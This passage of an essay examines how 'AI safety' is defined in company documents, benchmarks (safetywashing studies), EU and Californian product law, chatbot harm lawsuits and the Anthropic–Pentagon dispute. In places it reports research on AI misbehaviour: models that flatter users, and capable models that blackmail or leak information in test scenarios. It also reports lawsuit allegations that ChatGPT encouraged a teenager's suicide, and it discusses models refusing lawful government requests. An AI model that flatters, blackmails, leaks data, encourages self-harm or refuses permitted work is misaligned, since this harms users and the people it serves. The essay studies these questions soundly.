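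OpenAI has since filled part of the gap. Its 2026 framework commits it to investigating the cause of a safety incident and reporting the incident to the authorities where the law requires. These commitments help explain a harm, but they don't settle who will compensate an injured person.

The study's results describe how companies talk about responsibility in general, and only partly how they define safety. Just one of the seven search words was "safety", and the collection includes a report that OpenAI published under the EU's law on online content. Some of the material was already old, since one of the OpenAI pages calls GPT-4 the company's latest model. The researchers left out Microsoft because most of Microsoft's documents addressed other businesses, so the study provides little information about the assurances that corporate customers receive.

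De and colleagues also began with a critical position. They defined safety to include equitable access, transparency and accountability, so any silence about accountability would count against the companies. Discourse analysis relies on the reader's interpretation, and they accept that their readings cannot be generalised. They don't report how many of the 75 documents left accountability vague. A company would normally set out who pays for what in its contracts and terms of service, which aren't among the three types of document they list. The safest conclusion is that companies rarely volunteer this information when they write about safety for the public.

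### Tests that reward a better model

Companies also cite benchmark scores as evidence of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many of these scores rose whenever a model became more capable, whether or not anyone had worked on its safety. A company could then train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, which the researchers call "safetywashing".

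To get a single measure of capability, they first took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. They calculated the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the 12 scores that best separates the models from one another. If *B* is the table of scores, with a row for each model, and *PC*₁ is the list of weights, the capability score of model *i* is (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test scores.

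Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capability and again by each safety benchmark, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% no relation and −100% the reverse order. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues regarded anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
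|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting tricks written by people | −31.4% |
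| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

About half the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. The most capable models generally knew the most about ethics, but they were also more inclined to flatter. A company that reports only the ETHICS score has tested what its model knows about ethics but not how it behaves.

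WMDP is a quiz about dangerous science with the score reversed, so its correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's, but negative. Ren and colleagues considered it a poor tool for safetywashing because a company can't improve the score by training a bigger model, but it could do so by releasing a weaker one.

Sometimes the choice of formula decides the matter. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it claims to be 90% sure. Suppose one model always claims to be 90% sure and is right 90% of the time, while another claims 60% and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. But the Brier score, a common measure in which lower is better, adds a penalty for uncertainty to the calibration error. For a yes-or-no question the penalty is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of being right:

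0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for one model, and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for the other.

A more accurate model can get a much better Brier score even if its confidence is no better calibrated, because the score also penalizes wrong answers. Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy in chat models, compared with 20.1% for a measure without that penalty.

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" traces safetywashing to three causes. People assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that will win grants. It also questions whether good intentions can keep a benchmark from being misleading. BBQ, a test of bias, includes a version in which the text supplies the answer, as a contrast to the ambiguous questions meant to reveal bias. Scores on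 that version have a 76.8% correlation with capability, but Google DeepMind reported them as a safety measure.

The models in the study are now old, and the correlations may not hold for current ones. The method also cannot rule out that the companies with the most computing power spent the most on safety training, in which case a safety score could rise with capability because of real safety work.

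Wang and colleagues returned to the question in July 2026 with four benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models. They found that whether a benchmark tracked capability could depend on how they scored it. The usual score for R-Judge is F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. F1 had a 76% correlation with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When they scored the same answers by the share of harmless records that the model recognised as harmless, the correlation was only 16%. This second correlation had been 85% with their first nine models, which is a good reason to distrust such results when they come from only a few models.

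F1 has a further flaw. A program that labels every record "unsafe" catches all the unsafe ones, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct because that is the share of unsafe records in the test. Its score is

2 × 0.527 ÷ (1 + 0.527) = 0.690,

which beats five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. All five could tell safe from unsafe to some extent, and the program can't do so at all.

Wang and colleagues also used AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so a model that tries and fails can score as well as one that refuses. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the weakest of the 18 models that took the three main tests, came first on AgentHarm and last at recognising harmless records. Inability may have helped it, but Mistral-Nemo, which did even worse on hard science questions, finished fourth from the bottom on AgentHarm, so weakness alone doesn't make a model look safe.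 The three tests ranked the models so differently that a developer's choice of model could easily have depended on which score they used.

### When a more capable model is safer

A company accused of safetywashing can reply that greater capability often makes a model safer. If a nurse asks for a child's dose of a drug, a model that is better at arithmetic is less likely to get it wrong, whether the improvement came from safety work or from more computing power.

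Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents, but they argue that greater capability also makes a model more useful to someone building a weapon, so the overall risk may not fall. They think safety researchers should work on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger, and that machine-learning research should reserve the name "AI safety" for goals that can be separated from capability.

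This definition is useful for deciding which research to fund, but less so for judging products. A model can be safer for calculating doses than last year's even if nobody did any safety research. But a company that says it has "made progress on safety" implies that somebody did such research, and a score that rises with capability is weak evidence of that.

Wang and colleagues found signs that capability can help in one use and hurt in another. Models that scored higher on general knowledge and science tended to do better at simulated retail tasks, with a correlation of 60%. But more capable models tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios where they could blackmail someone or leak information, with a correlation of −44% between capability and avoiding such acts. The sample was only about 20 models, and a model may act differently when the situation is real. On these results, though,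 a shop could reasonably choose the more capable model to handle refunds but not give it access to staff email.

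## What safety means for consumer products

A company that wants a chatbot for its refunds desk can test several models and negotiate a contract. Product-safety law is meant for buyers who can't, such as a parent whose child has found a companion app (a chatbot that plays an invented friend and remembers earlier conversations). The law limits the seller's freedom to decide what "safe" means, and gives officials and injured customers a way to act when the seller gets it wrong.

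### A chest of drawers and an invented friend

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/988*) covers consumer goods where more specific EU rules leave a gap. Businesses may sell only "safe" products. A safe product presents no risk in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, or only the minimum risks compatible with that use, if those risks are acceptable and consistent with a high level of protection for consumers' health and safety. The regulation defines risk as engineers do, by combining the probability of harm with its severity.

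Furniture falls fully under these rules. A toddler may pull out the lower drawers of a chest, climb them and tip it over. This is predictable, so the manufacturer has to plan for it. Before selling the chest, the manufacturer must analyse its risks and draw up technical documents, which it keeps for ten years. It should first make the chest hard to tip and use warnings only for the risk that remains, which is also the order in Guide 51. If chests still fall on children, the manufacturer may have to recall them. A recall involves notifying customers directly and offering them a choice of remedies, according to EdLaw's summary of the law, *General Product Safety Regulation*.

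Much of this also applies to the companion app. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) count apps, including free ones, and chatbots as products, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. If children are likely to use an app made for adults, the company has to take that into account, even if the app is labelled "18+". The company must also consider vulnerable customers, the group for whom Kempermann and colleagues found chatbots' advice least safe.

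The chest and the app differ in how they can be tested. A laboratory can hang a known weight on an open drawer, and the result holds for every chest from the same production line, but the app writes a new reply for every user. The regulation lists "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" among the features to assess but gives no method for assessing them. For a chest, a European standard can provide the method, and authorities presume that a product that meets an officially listed standard is safe from the risks the standard covers. A company without a standard to follow must itself show how it dealt with each risk.

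The app also changes after the sale. According to the introductory notes to the European Union's regulation, a software update may substantially modify a product, and the company should then assess the risk again if the change affects safety. Whoever makes such a modification takes on the manufacturer's duties for it. This rule is simple enough to apply when one company does everything, but many small firms build their apps on a large developer's model. If the developer replaces that model, the invented friend's personality may change overnight. The app firm sold the product under its own name and the developer changed it, so each has some reason to hold the other responsible.

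Recall also works differently for software. The regulation defines it as getting a product back from consumers, but users can't return a conversation. A company can correct or withdraw a faulty model for every user at once, which is much easier than recalling furniture. But a user who has come to depend on the invented friend may find its sudden disappearance distressing.

### When poor sleep is a safety problem

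The regulation's introductory notes repeat the World Health Organization's definition of health, "complete physical, mental and social well-being", and state that manufacturers should consider the mental-health risks of connected products, especially for children. Under the European Commission's more specific guidelines, a product's design and foreseeable use should not harm consumers' cognitive abilities or cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. Official advice to all businesses that sell to European consumers therefore already covers the milder harms that Fearnley and Habli describe as vertical creep.

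The regulation's binding test allows minimum risks that are "considered acceptable". This is looser than requiring companies to guarantee complete well-being, which could keep even ordinary products off the market. But nobody has set an acceptable level of anxiety, and it is hard to see how anyone would choose one for a companion app. If an app comforts 6,000 lonely users and makes 60 others sleep badly, the regulation has no procedure for weighing the benefit against the harm. It excludes medicines because they already go through an assessment of risks and benefits before sale. An app that helps many people and harms a few is more like a medicine than a piece of furniture, but for now it comes under the same law as furniture.

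### The AI Act's "safety component"

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses "safety" more narrowly. Apart from its outright bans, its strictest rules for AI systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk", and a system can fall into that class by being a "safety component" of a regulated product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of "safety component" because lawmakers thought the old one could make too many systems high-risk.

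A component now counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance does not count. In a robotic lawnmower, the program that stops the blade when a camera detects a foot is a safety component, while the program that plans neat stripes is one only if a fault in it could send the mower at somebody. Providers have some influence over the classification because they decide what a program is for, but the failure test applies whatever purpose they state. The mower must also be a product that needs an outside assessment because of risks to health or safety.

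A companion app fits this scheme badly. Its conversation isn't meant to protect anyone from a machine, and a chatbot that flatters a deluded user may be doing what its training rewarded, so "failure or malfunctioning" describes it poorly. Unless another part of the AI Act applies, the app probably falls under the general product rules, which the Commission says cover "low-risk" AI products. The app could therefore count as low-risk even though American families blame similar products for deaths.

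The 2026 amendment does cite "potentially serious lasting psychological and other harms" to victims as a reason for banning "nudification" apps, which make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent. This ban, and another on systems that generate child sexual abuse material, use the same reasoning as the chest of drawers. A company breaks the law if it intends its system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company lacks reasonable safeguards, taking foreseeable misuse into account. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. Neither that phrase nor OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" specifies a number.

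According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026. It also postponed much of the AI Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the current timetable:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
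| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems inside regulated products |

The last of these was originally due in August 2027 but was delayed, partly because technical standards were missing. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management. The mower's manufacturer therefore has until 2028 to comply, but most of the standards describing how to do so are still unpublished.

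### A reminder every three hours

New York was the first American state to write rules specifically for companion chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025). California followed in October 2025 with *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025), which applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer-service bots, video-game characters that talk only about the game, and simple voice assistants. A toy bear that plays songs on command would probably be exempt, but the law would probably cover one that remembers a child's secret and asks about it the next day.

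The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator may not let the chatbot talk to anyone without a procedure for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The procedure must include referring users in crisis to a helpline, and the operator must publish its details. For users it knows to be minors, the operator must also take reasonable steps against sexual content and remind them at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

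SB 243 does not define a safe chatbot. It lists things an operator must do, most of which are easy to check, but an operator can do all of them and still run a harmful service. For example, a teenager who talks to the bot for two hours and fifty minutes every night may never see a break reminder. The extra duties toward minors depend on the operator knowing the user's age, whereas the European rules depend on whether children are likely to use the product. A 13-year-old who enters a false birthday may therefore lose protection in California that the European rules would still provide.

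From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The bill limits the reports to listed items, which don't include the number of users or conversations, so readers won't be able to calculate a referral rate. A count of 40,000 referrals, for example, could mean that many users were in distress or that the operator's detector flagged harmless messages such as song lyrics. The California Legislature's analysis of an earlier draft describes stronger measures, including regular independent audits and a ban on reward systems that encourage addictive use, but neither of these is in the final text. The American Academy of Pediatrics in California supported the earlier draft, and an industry coalition led by TechNet opposed it.

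### Safety as a promise to customers

American officials can also act against companies that mislead their customers. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, was investigating companies' chatbot policies by late 2025. States have gone further by suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and on 14 October eight attorneys general, including those of Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. Texas also sued that month, accusing OpenAI of releasing a chatbot that "often gives harmful advice and is addictive to children", in the words of Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

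In a case like this, a court has to decide what "safe" means, because the states have to show what OpenAI led parents to believe. The states' examples of harm go well beyond injury and include encouragement of violence and suicide, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, damage to critical thinking, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that commit computer crimes. Bernard and Hendrix note that the suits cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and that Iowa brought a separate count over the testing of autonomous agents.

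The alleged façade of safety is just as mixed. It includes the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, the company's non-profit origins and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Much of what AI companies call safety research has little to do with whether a 13-year-old should use a chatbot, but a parent who hears about it could easily take it as reassurance that the chatbot is suitable. If the courts agree, companies will have a financial reason to say which kind of safety they mean.

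### The Raine case

The best-known private suit began in August 2025, when Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the encyclopedia article *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, told him about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they sued for wrongful death, negligence and strict products liability.

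Strict liability makes a seller responsible for a defective product even if the seller took care. It normally applies to products and not to services or speech, so whether it covers a chatbot depends largely on which of these courts consider the chatbot to be. If they treat it as a product, according to a slide presentation from George Mason University (2026), it falls under a developed body of law that some call "highly punitive", with claims for bad design, faulty manufacture and missing warnings.

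In their design claim, the Raines allege that OpenAI already had technology for cutting off requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. Proof that a company could have used a safer design is powerful evidence in many American courts. It would carry less weight with European product regulators, since under the EU regulation the feasibility of a higher level of safety does not by itself make a product dangerous.

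On the day of the suit, OpenAI published a blog post saying it hoped to improve its safeguards, including by blocking content better and making emergency services easier to reach. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI made a fuller legal defence in a case over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. The first argument would be harder to use against the Raines if their account of the conversations is right, because Adam's own messages would have shown the danger he was in.

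The Raine case is now part of a larger proceeding. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), on a petition to coordinate the ChatGPT suits, lists it among them. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counts twelve cases in the February order. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that there were about two dozen by July and that lawyers expected 50 or more. The judge was then still working out how to proceed, and the litigation could last years. More families sued in October, including one that had lost a 15-year-old. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, lists "AI Safety" first among the issues it works on.

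### What a court can judge

Lawyers at Tech Justice Law and researchers who study loss of control both say they work on AI safety, but their jobs have little in common. The lawyers' clients have usually used the product or are related to someone who did. The harm has happened to a particular person, the seller can be identified and located, and there may be a word-for-word record of the conversation, which is better evidence than a burnt-out heater. The researchers are trying to prevent a harm that has not happened and that might leave nobody able to sue.

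The contrast is not perfect, because the people harmed are not always the users. The people shot at Florida State were not harmed by their own use of an AI product, and most victims of nudification apps are not the apps' customers.

Courts also judge harm one case at a time, which can give a different answer from a count of everyone affected. Suppose 100 of an app's million users would have died by suicide in a year without it. If the app prevents 20 of those deaths but causes 10 others, the total falls to 90, and a public-health researcher might call it a success. But the 20 people it saved will never testify, because they don't know who they are, and the families of the 10 who died have transcripts to show a court. The court may consider the app's benefits when it judges the design, but it still has to decide whether the company owes those families something. Neither way of counting is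 a mistake, and the choice between them raises Starr's problem of how to add up days of disability.

### Whether small harms crowd out large ones

People who worry about catastrophe have a reasonable complaint about calling consumer protections "safety". A legislator who has voted for break reminders may feel that AI safety is dealt with. A company can announce new protections for teenagers under the heading "Safety" in the same month that its most capable model gets too little scrutiny.

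One argument for the consumer definition of safety is that far more people will encounter a chatbot that gives bad advice than will ever read a catastrophic-risk policy. Another is that it imposes enforceable duties. A Californian injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue the operator, while nobody outside OpenAI can enforce the company's example of 50 deaths in the same way.

There is also some evidence that concern about consumer harm has not crowded out concern about catastrophic risk. California passed SB 243, but it also imposed some of the requirements on catastrophic risk that OpenAI wrote its 2026 framework to meet. Research on misalignment and the most advanced models kept growing fast while consumer lawsuits accumulated. The state suits over misleading parents have also raised the issue of rogue agents in court, where officials may be able to demand documents that OpenAI would not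 otherwise publish. The two concerns may still compete for the time of a particular legislator or safety team, and consumer law would be a poor substitute for rules about catastrophe because it mostly applies after somebody has been hurt.

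## What safety means in military use

Armed forces buy some products in order to hurt people, whereas consumer law mostly deals with products that hurt people by mistake. The US military's engineers count only unplanned harm as a mishap, so they don't count it as a mishap when a missile kills the soldiers its operator aimed at. That definition is enough for the people who store and load the missile, but not for judging whether it will hit the right building or whether anyone should fire it.

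People who argue about military AI use "safe" in at least four senses. They may mean that a system won't injure the side that uses it, that it will work when soldiers need it, that it will spare civilians as the laws of war require, or that nobody will use it for certain purposes.

### Four meanings, four documents

The American standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882E, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and amended in 2023, mainly concerns accidents. Engineers rate the risk of each possible mishap, with any death in the worst category of severity, and the higher the risk, the more senior the official who must accept it. A new program has no failure record, so for software engineers instead assess how much control the program has. A program that can set off a hazard before anyone can intervene needs far more analysis and testing than one that only informs an operator. A chatbot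 advising a staff officer would therefore rank fairly low, provided the officer really checks what it says.

Reliability is the main focus of JSP 936, the directive on "dependable" AI that the UK's Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It applies the ministry's ethical principles, one of which requires AI systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. For troops in combat, a tool that doesn't work can be as deadly as one that explodes too early. A missile that fails to launch may hurt nobody nearby, but the ship relying on it could sink.

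The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians, and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The harm they permit therefore depends on the value of the target, so no fixed annual figure like Starr's could express it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, aims to reduce failures that lead to "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or things that commanders did not intend to hit. It requires designers to leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires many autonomous weapons to pass a review by senior officials. It doesn't ban such weapons or specify which level of judgement is appropriate.

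Limits on use are different because they can apply even to a system that works perfectly. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 left as few of these limits as possible. The strategy's section on responsible AI was titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Hegseth told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts the clause agrees to let its AI be used in any lawful autonomous weapon. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without asking its suppliers, but it needs a supplier's consent to change a contract, which helps explain why a company might want a limit in its contract.

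### A refusal that is both safe and unsafe

The consumer version of ChatGPT refuses requests to rank possible targets for drone strikes, as The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes. This is sensible for a public product, because the company does not know who is asking. But if the user is a staff officer with legal authority to plan the strikes, the same refusal is an equipment failure.

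The officer might also get an answer that is wrong. The four meanings of safety give different verdicts on the two outcomes:

| Meaning of "safe" | The model refuses | The model lists a school as a barracks |
|---|---|---|
| No accidents to one's own side | Safe, unless troops are waiting for the answer | Safe |
| Reliable on the mission | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Protects civilians | Safe | Unsafe, unless somebody catches the mistake |
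| Within the limits on use | Safe | Depends on the rules and on who makes the final decision |

When an AI system refuses a request, the officer using it notices at once and can use another method. A mistaken target looks like all the others on a target list, so a buyer who measures only refusals misses the errors that are harder to notice.

The Pentagon asked about refusals in contract text obtained by The Intercept, which describes special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says it rejected that wording. The text gives no figure, and a refusal rate alone would not show which requests a model refused. If officers sent 10,000 requests, 20 of them unlawful, a model that refused only those 20 would have a refusal rate of 0.2%, and so would a model that refused 20 lawful requests and helped with all the unlawful ones. A model that refused nothing would have the lowest rate. The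 Pentagon could reasonably reply that its officers and lawyers should decide what is lawful because they know more about the situation than the model does, but they would then have to catch all 20 unlawful requests themselves.

Refusals cause problems in civilian work too. In 2025, the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude, refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with the government and its partners to fix this. The incident later became evidence in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

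### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and from March 2025 it used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. Its rules allowed agencies to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare", in which a system picks and attacks targets by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the Pentagon used the model.

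Neither limit prevented Claude from being used in war. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in bombing Iran, including for "target identification". Software that helps people choose targets is not a fully autonomous weapon, so a limit on such weapons does not rule it out.

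In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on another of its platforms, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most but kept two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, from December to early March. The emails became public at the end of June 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight*.

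Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. Anthropic also thought that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. A better model could remove the objection to autonomous weapons by passing its tests, but it would strengthen most of the objection to surveillance because it would be better at surveillance.

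Michael had a practical complaint. By his account, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon at a meeting on 4 December that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an "approval role" in operations. An officer would understandably dislike having to phone a supplier in the middle of a crisis.

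He was also disturbed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) links this to press reports about the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's worries "understandable", and set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, a label that shuts a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to the armed forces and the second that they can't do without it.

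Amodei refused in public on 26 February. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote that the company's terms would never outweigh "the safety, the readiness, or the lives of American troops". Amodei and Hegseth both appealed to safety, but Amodei was worried that a model might attack the wrong people, and Hegseth that soldiers might lack a tool they needed.

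Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, and Anthropic received the letter on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, writing, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts on 9 March, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) The laws define a supply-chain risk differently. The 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise "subvert" it. The 2018 law concerns "any person" who may do such things or "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny its function.

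Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, heard the case under the older law. In March she issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the measures but left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she struck down the designation, holding that the law was aimed at covert acts and that a company that openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. She also found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public.

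Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. The undisputed evidence in Judge Lin's order was that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and that the model doesn't change by itself. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin also noted that Michael had written the risk assessment while negotiating with the company, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

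On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result in the case under the 2018 law, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic admits training restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from doing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". The law's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the opinion as Bot Mutiny quotes it. The court responded to the claim that an installed model can't change by saying that the Pentagon can't use old models forever, and that each new version brings more of Anthropic's training. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's fear of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations.

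The argument about new versions is much stronger than the theory of a hidden off-switch, and it applies to every supplier, since they all train their models' behaviour. The Pentagon and its contractors test each new version of Claude before they install it, and Lin faulted the government for never explaining why that was not enough. It may not be enough, because tests can miss a rare refusal, just as they can miss a dangerous ability. But the CDC's refusals came from a commercial model that Anthropic then helped to adapt, so they are weak evidence about how Claude Gov would behave in battle.

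Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic would agree that models like Claude can behave unpredictably, which is why it kept Claude away from autonomous weapons. The judges treated this unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon remove Claude altogether. Neither conclusion supports placing fewer restrictions on an equally unpredictable model from another company.

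The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought "manipulate" in the 2018 law meant something deceptive, because it follows words such as "sabotage". She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress described the threats it had in mind.

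Since the two laws differ, both courts could be right about what counts as a supply-chain risk. They disagree more directly about the government's motive. Lin concluded that it was retaliating against Anthropic's speech, while the appeals court concluded that it was reacting to a refused contract term. The record contains evidence for both conclusions, because the refusal and the public criticism came within days of each other.

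Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. Until it does, the label under the 2018 law remains in force, but the one under the older law does not. A win might come too late to restore much of the work. In September, Michael told reporters that the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher’s AI Warning* (2026). Other parts of the government were less wary of the company. The National Security Agency (NSA), which belongs to the Defense Department, started using Anthropic's Mythos model in April, according to news reports in Lin's record.

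### Who knows and who decides

A supplier that has trained a model and seen it fail may know of weaknesses the buyer hasn't found. Amodei made this argument in January, when he told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and weren't a judgment of how well the Pentagon runs operations. The Pentagon had already accepted part of this argument. In July 2025 contracts that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to provide "risk forecasting" so that the department could understand the dangers of coming models. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer and co-author of the charge of safety revisionism, objects that companies shouldn't be the ones to report on the risks of their own products.

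The supplier knows much less about how its tools are used. Bloomberg News asked Amodei whether Anthropic's tools had played a part in an American airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and he said he did not know. The Pentagon knows the target, the rules of engagement and the alternatives. Judging whether a particular risk is tolerable requires both the supplier's knowledge and the Pentagon's.

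The Pentagon's best argument is about authority, since Americans can vote out the president who commands the armed forces but did not elect Anthropic. Starr's division of labour also favours the Pentagon here, because it would have Anthropic estimate how often Claude fails and leave public officials to decide how much failure to accept. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, says in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a supplier creates "operational uncertainty" when it keeps control over lawful uses of something a mission depends on. An officer who plans around a tool has to know beforehand that it will be available.

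This argument has a gap, because what counts as "lawful" changes. If existing law fails to deal with AI surveillance, as Anthropic believes, then a clause allowing every lawful use leaves much of the decision to government lawyers. Congress, which is also one of society's decision-makers, did not write the clause.

A company that declines to sell also has less power than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. The two sides were therefore closer than their public statements implied, and much of the lawsuit concerns what the government may do to a company after it refuses. The argument about authority would be much stronger if every company with a good enough model imposed the same limits, because a handful of executives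 would then set military policy.

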